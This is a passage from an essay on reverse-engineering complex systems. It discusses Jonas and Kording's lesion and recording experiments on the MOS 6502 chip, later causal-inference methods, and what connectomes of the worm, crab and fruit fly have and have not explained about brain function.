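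Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replied that organisms, unlike radios, carry their history with them. Kamoun imagines aliens who model every circuit in a smartphone perfectly but still cannot say why its keyboard begins with QWERTY. They find out by comparing phones, some of which have AZERTY keyboards, and eventually coming across old typewriters. Kamoun is right about the origin of traits, but this does not answer Lazebnik, who wanted to know why a particular radio was silent. Kamoun also argues that biologists can now edit genomes much as programmers write apps, without deeply understanding the hardware. That may well be true, and it is another reason not to take a successful repair as proof of understanding.

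### The chip as a laboratory animal

Neuroscientists had their own versions of the story. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few whose only fault is in the display. All of them have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

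Jonas and Kording did the experiments. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas writes that the project grew out of a circular problem in neuroscience. Researchers need data to test their analysis algorithms, but they need tested algorithms to know whether the data are worth collecting. A microprocessor avoids this problem because engineers understand it at every level.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Hobbyists in the Visual6502 project had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, taken 72 overlapping photographs of the silicon through a microscope, and traced the layers with software and by hand. This gave them a netlist, a complete record of the chip's 3,510 transistors and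 the wires between them. Jonas and Kording treat it as the chip's connectome, neuroscientists' term for a map of all the connections in a nervous system. Programmers used the netlist to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip was only starting them up.

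The microprocessor was in most ways much easier to study than a brain. It had one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It did exactly the same thing every time, and the experimenters could record or alter any part of it.

### What a good answer looks like

They also knew what they should find. A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out. The decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include registers, which each hold one byte (eight binary digits), and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. One instruction might add the contents of two registers, and the next might store the result in memory.

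Each of these parts has its own explanation. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, built partly from one-digit adders. A one-digit adder takes two inputs and produces a sum and a carry. Given 0 and 1, it produces sum 1 and carry 0. Given 1 and 1, it produces sum 0 and carry 1, because one plus one is 10 in binary. Engineers build this adder from logic gates such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. A NAND gate can be made from a few transistors.

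Computer science undergraduates learn all this. Jonas and Kording did not expect neuroscience's methods to recover all of it, but they hoped the results would at least point towards parts such as registers and adders.

### The wiring diagram

They began with the connections. They had already published an algorithm and tried it on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers, and they used those results. The algorithm groups transistors so that the groups two transistors belong to, and the distance between the two transistors, predict whether they are connected. Neuroscientists use the same kind of analysis to look for cell types.

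The algorithm found sensible groups. The transistors in one group store a digit in time with the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the chip's parts in step. Two other groups mostly worked as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another controlled when the registers could read from or write to a shared set of wires. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect how the designers wired it, though a neuroscientist might have reported them as several cell types. The groups also fall far short of explaining how the chip works, and Jonas and Kording could say what each one did only because engineers already knew.

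Jonas and Kording see some use in wiring diagrams, since they needed the chip's diagram to build their simulation. But the simulation also depended on knowing exactly what a transistor does with its inputs. Neuroscientists do not know this for each neuron and synapse, which matters for the connectomes of small animals.

### One transistor at a time

Researchers lesion a system by disabling part of it to see what fails. Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor, one at a time, by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They counted a lesion as breaking a game if the chip never drew the game's first frame.

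Lesioning any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game. Lesioning any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors each stopped two games when lesioned and 186 stopped just one. (These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) By the usual logic of lesion studies, any of the 186 that is needed only for *Donkey Kong* is a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

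Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations that any program may use, such as one step of an addition. If only one of the games happens to subtract two numbers before its first frame, breaking the subtraction circuit would stop that game alone, and a fourth game could give a different result.

The lesions that had no effect are just as hard to interpret. A processor has very little redundancy, so robustness, Csete and Doyle's explanation for most of *E. coli*'s non-essential genes, would not explain them. Many of the 1,565 transistors probably did nothing that mattered before the first frame appeared.

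Even the 1,560 fatal lesions are ambiguous, because leaving a transistor on is different from removing it. A transistor stuck on can hold a shared wire at one voltage and so stop undamaged parts from working. The experiment shows that the games cannot start with that transistor stuck on, but not that they need it.

### Recording the chip's activity

To use methods designed for neurons, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", the term for a neuron's brief electrical pulse. They then measured tuning, the relation between a unit's activity and some property of the input or output, by plotting each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed.

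A few transistors were strongly tuned to pixel brightness. Some responded most to one brightness, as many visual neurons respond most to a particular stimulus, and others had more complicated tuning curves. Jonas and Kording show five examples, and they know from the chip's design that none has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They guess that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If a game first draws a dark screen and then a bright one, any transistor that is more active in the later stage will appear to be tuned to bright pixels.

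They next looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the transistors were not independent. Shuffling the data to simulate independent transistors gave the wrong answer for how often many of them switched at once. A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each transistor switches at random in a tenth of all time steps and, in one step out of a thousand, all 64 switch together. The correlation between any two of them is only about 0.01, yet 64 independent transistors would practically never all switch at once.

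Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong collective ones in real neurons, and many hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip's parts interact in a very simple way and produce nearly the same statistics, so the statistics are weak evidence about the interactions that produce them.

Electrodes in the brain often pick up the summed activity of many nearby cells, which neuroscientists call the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated it by adding up the switching within each of several regions of the chip and smoothing the result. The traces closely resembled brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, and the power at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Many neuroscientists take region-specific rhythms as a clue to how brain areas communicate, and a power law as a sign that the brain is near a critical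 point between order and disorder. On the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry no messages, and there is little reason to think that a processor is near a critical point.

### Looking for causes and for hidden variables

Granger causality is a method for inferring from recordings which region influences which. The experimenter fits two models that predict region *Y*'s activity at time *t*. One uses only *Y*'s own past, and the other also uses the past of region *X*:

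*Y*<sub>t</sub> = Σ *a*<sub>k</sub>*Y*<sub>t−k</sub> + *e*<sub>t</sub>

*Y*<sub>t</sub> = Σ *a*′<sub>k</sub>*Y*<sub>t−k</sub> + Σ *b*<sub>k</sub>*X*<sub>t−k</sub> + *e*′<sub>t</sub>

If the errors *e*′ are clearly smaller than the errors *e*, then *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. This measures how well one region predicts another, but a region can predict another's activity without causing it. If a third region sends a signal that reaches *X* after one step and *Y* after two, *X* will predict *Y* even though silencing *X* would leave *Y* unchanged. Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other recorded regions into account, which helps only if the common source is among them.

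They applied it to five regions that each belong to a known part of the chip. The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits (which record facts about the last result) and that the registers influence the accumulator (the register where results of arithmetic go). But in *Pitfall* it found no influence of the accumulator on the other registers, although there obviously is one, and in *Donkey Kong* it indicated that the two parts of the decoder communicate, although they work independently. Someone without the engineers' account could not have told which results were right.

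The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. Matrix factorisation looks for a few underlying signals that together account for a mass of recordings. With the data in a table **X**, one row per transistor and one column per time step, it finds two smaller tables whose product is as close as possible to the original:

**X** ≈ **WH**

Here **H** contains six time courses, and **W** gives how much each contributes to every transistor's activity. No entry in either matrix can be negative. Jonas and Kording compared the six time courses with 25 signals whose purpose on the chip they knew. Two closely followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that indicates to memory whether the processor is reading or writing.

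This was the most successful of the analyses, since the clock and the read–write signal are real and important. But the comparison favoured the method. Six time courses and 25 signals give 150 possible matches, and the paper shows the ones that were easiest to interpret. Jonas and Kording also chose six components by hand because that number gave the most readable result. An investigator without the list of signals would have had six unlabelled curves. Knowing that a chip has a clock and uses memory also does not explain how it adds.

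### From the chip to the brain

Jonas and Kording ask how we could expect neuroscience's methods to work on the brain if they fail on a simple processor. Lazebnik had similarly argued that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one.

The argument depends on the unstated assumption that a simpler system is easier to study with the same method, which is often false. A doctor can learn a great deal about a heart with a stethoscope, but nothing about a pocket calculator. Lesion studies might likewise work quite well on brains, if particular regions do particular jobs, and fail on a chip whose parts are used by every program. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than the processor.

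A more modest conclusion does not depend on the premise. The chip showed tuning curves, regional rhythms, power laws and weak pairwise correlations that looked much like those in brains, but none of them meant what neuroscientists usually take them to mean. So finding one of these patterns in a brain does not establish the usual interpretation without further evidence. I think critics have found this part of the paper the hardest to refute.

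### Objections and replies

Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people there told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper stated something that most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said aloud. Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading".

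Sejnowski pointed out that brains, unlike the microprocessor, vary in how they respond to the same situation and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. This variation makes recordings harder to read, and the spare circuits hide the effects of lesions. He added that evolution has made brains highly specialised, for instance at spotting an angry face, which might help the methods. A neuron's response to faces could then be a better guide to its function than a transistor's response to brightness. Jonas and Kording answer that even well-studied visual areas contain a great variety of cells, so the localisation of function is only a rough approximation.

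Sejnowski's best objection is that any number of programs can run on one chip, whereas in the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". The differences between *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* are in the games' code, so the search for *Donkey Kong* transistors was bound to fail. But Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead them to registers and adders, not to explain the games. Registers and adders are in the hardware, and the methods mostly failed to find them. Trained networks are more like brains than chips in this respect, because training stores what they learn in the weights.

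Another objection is that starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so testing whether a game starts cannot isolate any of them. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that a damaged chip either crashes or runs, while a damaged brain usually changes its behaviour by degrees. Brain lesions can therefore provide more information than a list of crashes. Benster describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, and one, in an area researchers thought important for swimming, made them swim more often.

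Jonas and Kording largely accept this objection. They write that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists have the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement.

Michael Lewicki, who works on neural processing, told *Communications of the ACM* that one group's failure to work out a microprocessor does not mean that a whole field, with decades to develop specialised tools and theories, will fail with the brain. This is fair, and Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the naive use of the methods. But naive use is common. In a public question-and-answer session for *PLOS Science Wednesday* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), Kording said that the statisticians who work on "functional connectivity" know it does not measure causation, but that every experimentalist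 he had discussed it with wanted to read it causally.

The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) raises the possibility that the real mistake is to think of the brain as a computer. Even if so, neuroscientists will still use lesions and tuning curves, and need to know when to trust the results.

### Better lesions and better causal inference

Some later researchers tried to improve the methods. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, took up the lesion result and argued that disabling one part at a time is misleading in itself. If a machine has two parts and can run with either one, removing just one has no effect, so single lesions make both look useless.

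Their alternative is to disable parts in many combinations and calculate each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A part's Shapley value is how much it improves performance when added, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added to an empty machine. In the two-part machine, whichever part is added first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of one half.

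Fakhar and Hilgetag tried this on a small artificial network that played *Space Invaders*, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing one neuron, number 0, made almost no difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. By Shapley value, neuron 0 was the most important in the network, which single lesions had failed to show. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar, Kording and colleagues (2025) have since used the method to trace individual pixels or words in a network's output to its units.

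It would probably help less with the chip. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors is enough to crash the games, and only about three in a thousand random sets of ten would include none of these, so nearly every combination would crash them too. A Shapley value also measures only how much a part contributes, not what it does.

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502. As before, they altered one transistor at a time, but looked for changes in the other transistors within half a clock cycle rather than waiting to see whether a game started. This gave them a list of direct, or nearly direct, causes and effects.

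The list helps explain why the earlier results were so confusing. One transistor had no effect on any other at the moment it was tested, although it was wired to others. Another affected much of the chip at one moment and very little at two earlier ones. A transistor's influence depends on what the chip is doing at the time, so neither the wiring nor a single lesion is enough to establish it.

Wang and Kording then asked whether a transformer could learn to recognise causal pairs from recordings alone. They trained it on half the transistors during *Donkey Kong*, with the causal pairs labelled, and tested it on the other half. The table gives each method's average precision, where 1 is perfect. Causal pairs are rare (about 300 out of 36,000 in one stretch of the recording), so random guessing would score about 0.01.

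| Game | Correlation | Granger causality | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Donkey Kong* | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| *Pitfall* | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| *Space Invaders* | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The transformer did far better than the standard methods, even on games it had not seen. But it had to be trained on thousands of known causes and effects from the same chip. To get equivalent data for a brain, neuroscientists would have to do a huge number of the experiments that the method is supposed to replace. The output is also just a list of cause-and-effect pairs, so a person would still have to work out that certain transistors together perform addition.

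### Knowing what to look for

Engineers have learned new things about the 6502 from the same photographs. Steil's talk on the Visual6502 work, *Reverse Engineering the MOS 6502 CPU*, includes findings about "illegal" opcodes, instruction codes that the designers never defined but that still make the chip do something. The netlist therefore contained enough information for people who already knew what a processor was. Archaeology Magazine reports that Bill Mensch, one of the chip's main designers, calls himself a "tall, thin man", engineers' slang for someone who understands a processor from the silicon to the complete system.

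*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computations. Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. The search would have been feasible if they had also known how the chip represents numbers in binary and controlled the inputs to the region they were testing. The same inference from function to mechanism worked for chemotaxis. In the question-and-answer session, Jonas complained that neuroscientists too often neglect Marr's computational level.

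For the brain, though, nobody has a list of parts equivalent to "register" and "adder". Jonas and Kording admit that if the brain is simple, somebody may guess the right model and confirm it, but that if it is not, guessing may never produce the right model. Benster suggests starting from the smallest parts instead. An experimenter could apply chosen voltages to one transistor and watch the output, then do the same with a few transistors to discover the logic gates, then with an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to put the pieces together. This might well work on the chip, but it requires the experimenter to know where one module ends and the next begins, and Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules in this way.

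*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to both Lazebnik and the chip study by asking for a formal definition of successful reverse engineering. It proposes that a summary of a circuit should preserve both which outputs follow from which inputs and how the circuit computes them.

Jonas and Kording recommend experiments that isolate one computation at a time, better theories, and analysis methods that look for parts within parts or compare several processors. They also recommend that neuroscientists try new methods on processors, where they can check the answer, before trusting them on brains. Researchers who study artificial networks have adopted the same idea and test their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know.

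## Worm, crab and fly: what wiring diagrams gave biology

Biologists who map a nervous system get its connectome but, unlike Jonas and Kording with their chip, they don't know how each part behaves. The best connectomes include the number of synapses (the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another) between each pair of neurons, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers have used a worm, a crab and a fruit fly to test how much they can explain without that information.

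### The worm's 302 neurons

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced the neurons from slice to slice. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the diagram still had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. The same neurons occur in every worm, with largely the same connections, so one diagram can stand for the species.

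The diagram has helped biologists work out how particular circuits turn sensation into movement. They have also used it to compute many statistics. According to *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, the worm's neurons form clusters joined by short paths, and a few neurons are highly connected hubs. Social networks and the internet have the same features, so biologists can learn little from these statistics about what a worm's nervous system does.

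Even for a single connection, a wiring diagram may not show whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other. The worm's neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide (a short chain of amino acids that acts as a signal).

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

To find out where signals go, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron for a fraction of a second, and recorded the activity of the other neurons in the head, moving on to another neuron every 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all the pairs in the head. Of the measured pairs, 1,310, or 6 per cent, responded consistently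 enough to count as functionally connected. Many of the others passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence.

A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so the team simulated the whole network rather than comparing the responses directly with synapse counts. They took connection strengths from the connectome, estimated the signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall agreement was poor. *R*² was below 0, which means the predictions were worse than giving every pair the average response. Agreement stayed poor when Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements without adding any connections.

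One reason is that neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing peptides that drift through the surrounding fluid. When the team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with impaired peptide release, they found fewer functional connections, and anatomy predicted the responses somewhat better, though still poorly.

The neuron RID is the clearest case. In ordinary worms, stimulating it activated three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should hardly have responded. In the mutants, these responses shrank or vanished. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in ordinary worms and unconnected in the mutants, and they think the true number is higher. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as those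 between other connected pairs.

The *R*² result is weaker evidence against the wiring diagram than it seems, because a wrong assumption about timing in the simulation would also have lowered the score. The RID result avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a simulation. Both results come from worms in poor condition, which carried many added genes and crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed, so their signalling may differ from that of healthy worms. Still, the measured signals predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than synapse counts or the simulation did.

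### One rhythm from many circuits in the crab

In crabs, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the stomach muscles. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron (PD, LP and PY) fire bursts in a fixed order. Modellers usually reduce this circuit to three cells and seven inhibitory synapses, treating PD and a neuron electrically coupled to it as a single pacemaker.

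In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the three-cell circuit. They varied the synapses' strengths and the cells' membrane properties, which depend on how many ion channels of each kind a cell has. Very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the pacemaker inhibits a second cell with strength *w*, and the inhibition then fades with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. The second cell fires when the inhibition has fallen to a level θ, which depends on its membrane. The delay before it fires is

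*t* = τ ln(*w*/θ)

The delay is 139 milliseconds both with *w* = 4 and θ = 1 and with *w* = 8 and θ = 2, because it depends only on the ratio of *w* to θ. A drug that halved the strength of the synapse would reduce both delays to 69 milliseconds, so it would not distinguish the two circuits. Adding a constant inhibition of 0.5 would distinguish them, because the delay would become 208 milliseconds in the first circuit and 167 in the second.

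More realistic models have many more unknown parameters. The pyloric circuit model in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* has 31. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, the general reason for the ambiguity is that a circuit has far more parameters than its output has independent features. Many different circuits must therefore produce the same output. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), a set of simplified circuits all produced their bursts in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

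Real crabs vary too. In the conference lecture *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reported that many of the important parameters differ two- to sixfold between animals, and concluded that each crab probably has its own way of producing a good enough rhythm. The rhythm continues through large changes in temperature, acidity or potassium but breaks down under extreme conditions, and these breakdowns reveal differences between animals that had seemed alike.

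So someone who knew the pyloric rhythm and its wiring perfectly still could not work out the properties of the synapses and membranes in the crab that produced it. This problem is called non-identifiability, which means that several explanations fit all the evidence equally well. Robustness helped biologists choose between mechanisms for chemotaxis, but no theorem like the one about integral feedback lets them infer a set of ion channels from the order in which neurons burst.

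How much this matters depends on how detailed an explanation has to be. For many purposes, it is a good explanation to say that a pacemaker inhibits two other cells and that they recover at different times, and this may be true of nearly all these circuits. But predicting what blocking one type of channel will do to a particular crab requires the numbers for that crab. The membrane properties may also matter more than the synapses. In a 2025 study of a similar model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own currents, which no wiring diagram includes.

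### Why a connectome is necessary but not enough

In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cornelia Bargmann, who works on the worm, and Marder asked what biologists need to know besides the connections to understand brain function. They stressed the neurons' own dynamics, parallel pathways, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how easily neurons fire or how strongly synapses act. Because of neuromodulators, one set of connections can work as several circuits, and the animal's chemical state determines which is active.

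A developing fruit fly performs a fixed sequence of movements called pupal ecdysis, controlled by a series of hormones and neuromodulators. Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, mapped the neurons on which these chemicals act and found that these neurons form the layers of the network that runs the sequence. A map of synapses alone would not have shown this organisation.

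Biologists still need to know the connections, because these limit the routes a fast signal can take. Even the crab modellers had to know which cells inhibit which before they could vary anything else.

### Running the fly's brain as a simulation

In October 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a working simulation with almost nothing added. Every neuron follows the same equation for its voltage *v*:

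*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*<sub>rest</sub>)

Here *T* is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, *g* in each downstream neuron rises or falls by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, depending on the predicted transmitter, and the change fades within a few milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest. One spike arriving through ten synapses raises the voltage by about 0.4 millivolts, so a neuron usually needs many spikes close together to fire. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse was the model's only free parameter.

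When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 (a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube) fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 versions. They then compared the model's predictions with results from living flies, in which they could activate or silence chosen neurons with light.

Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Biologists had linked a class of taste neurons called Ir94e with attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and the flies behaved that way. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons on the antenna would strongly activate a grooming neuron and a second group would not, though both connect to it directly, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Recordings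 confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons caused the difference, which would have been hard to guess from the direct connections alone.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 per cent were right. This figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. In the largest test, the team activated 106 types of neuron in turn to see which would make the fly extend its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 would, and ten of those did, but so did four others. A model that always predicted "no extension" would have been right for 92 of the 106. Excluding this test, 84 per cent of the predictions were right, which is still impressive for a model with one free parameter.

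The model missed the role of a neuron type called Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. Disrupting peptide production in these cells had the same effect on the flies' behavior as silencing the cells, so Usnea probably works through peptides.

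### Adding the task to the wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the wiring with knowledge of what the circuit is for. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but neurons of the same type shared their properties, so only 734 numbers were unknown. Without using any recordings from flies, the team set these numbers by gradient descent, training the model to estimate motion in video clips.

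They trained 50 such models and compared them with 26 published studies of real neurons. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the neuron responds more to brightening or to dimming light. The median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32, and the model that did best at the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the neurons known as T4 and T5 detect moving edges.

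Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters did well on brightening and dimming but badly on the direction of motion. Models trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types, not between single neurons, also did badly. These results are good evidence for working from function to mechanism, although knowing the function helped only in combination with very detailed wiring.

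Training did not always produce the fly's own solution. In real flies, a neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. Some of the 50 models reproduced this, with an average task error of 5.297. Others had T4c respond to downward motion and reversed the roles of two neurons that feed into it, with an average error of 5.316. The difference of 0.019 would be weak evidence for choosing between opposite mechanisms, but one recording from a real T4c neuron settles both the direction it responds to and the roles of the two input neurons.

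In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) found more disagreement among the same 50 models. Silencing the outputs of T4 and T5 nearly abolished motion detection on the test clips in 40 of them but not in the other ten. Real flies turn when they look at a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients, and this response depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 models would show the effect, but three showed it for one version of the pattern, three others for the other version, and none for both. A model can therefore match dozens of known responses and still differ from the fly in how it uses the same cells.

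### When wiring fixes activity

The cell types in the fly's visual system are unusually regular, so the success there may not carry over to other circuits. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of artificial networks to test whether wiring determines activity. A "teacher" network stands for the real nervous system. A "student" network has the same connections but must learn the properties of the teacher's units through training. The wiring often did not determine the activity, even when the network's task was known. Recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons could supply the missing information.

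Lappalainen and colleagues had run a similar test with networks that recognise handwritten digits. The typical correlation between a neuron's real and predicted activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when four fifths did. Adding even noisy estimates of the connections' strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Nervous systems are sparsely connected, which is encouraging for connectomics, but knowing the strengths clearly improves predictions a great deal.

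Unmeasured properties can also change whether the real wiring appears better for some purpose than a shuffled version. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examined a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours. When Liu adjusted the unknown properties to make the real wiring work well, it remembered odours with an accuracy 0.09 higher than a shuffled version. The difference was the same when Liu adjusted the properties separately for each wiring. But when Liu allowed only values consistent with recordings from flies, the real wiring's accuracy was 0.09 lower.

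The results depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one particular subtype. When that share was set to about 44 per cent, as recordings suggest, the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be wrong somewhere. Other claims held in every version of the test, for example that separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment improve learning.

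### Simulated animals

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the simulated brain is Shiu's model joined to Lappalainen's. A few of the brain model's outputs steer separate programs already trained to imitate a fly's movements, and the team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. Visual input had little influence on the simulated fly's behavior.

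Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington used a worm's connectome to make a simulated fly body walk, after training another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, points out that a random network might have done as well as Eon's. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the result is not a full copy of a fly. A simulated body's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence about the brain model driving it unless someone also tests the body with the wrong brain model.

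Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did include such a comparison in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They used a newer connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and kept the published values of Shiu's model. In a simulated body, the network reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of arenas. When they reassigned each neuron's connections to random partners, it reached 18 per cent. When they switched off the senses and played back the original leg commands, the body reached 2 per cent, so the behaviour also depended on feedback from the surroundings.

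This is much better evidence that the wiring matters, though Liu's objection applies to it, since the rewired network had to use values chosen for the real one. The simulation also uses a hand-written rule to convert the firing of leg neurons into steps. With this rule, the simulated fly turns away from the side of the stimulated neuron, while a real fly would turn towards it.

Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 known pathways outside the body against criteria they had written down in advance, and seven passed. One failed because the map omits gap junctions, which let current pass directly between cells. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but it makes only 13 ordinary synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, and in the model these were too weak to drive that neuron. In a living fly, gap junctions also connect the two cells, and the pathway worked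 once the team added them by hand. In another part of the model, an odour activated 68 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies, until the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent.

Connectomes have been a very useful source of hypotheses. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes how biologists noticed eight neurons that contact the giant fibre in an unusual place, predicted that these neurons would affect escape, and confirmed by experiment that they make the giant fibre easier to excite. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from connections alone that six types of cell in the fly's visual system respond to the orientation of shapes, a prediction specific enough for an experiment to refute.

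No whole-brain connectome exists for the mouse, and researchers are still discussing how to make one. The main resource is MICrONS, a map of part of the visual cortex that combines anatomy with recorded activity for nearly 12,000 neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* reports that artificial networks modelled on the MICrONS wiring did better at decision tasks than networks without that constraint. This result may help engineers, but it does not show how a mouse makes decisions.

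### What nobody had measured

The table lists the main gaps in what biologists knew about each animal once they had its wiring. A trained network's weights fill the first gap, which is one reason to expect networks to be easier to study than animals.

| | Worm | Crab | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strengths | Randi and colleagues measured the combined effect of all routes between two neurons, not the strength of each synapse | Differ between animals, so values from one crab may not fit another | Synapse counts are known; Shiu and colleagues assumed one strength per synapse, and Lappalainen and colleagues fitted strengths by training |
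| Cell properties | Modellers assumed typical timings and thresholds | Membrane currents also differ between animals | Shiu and colleagues gave all neurons the same properties and no resting activity |
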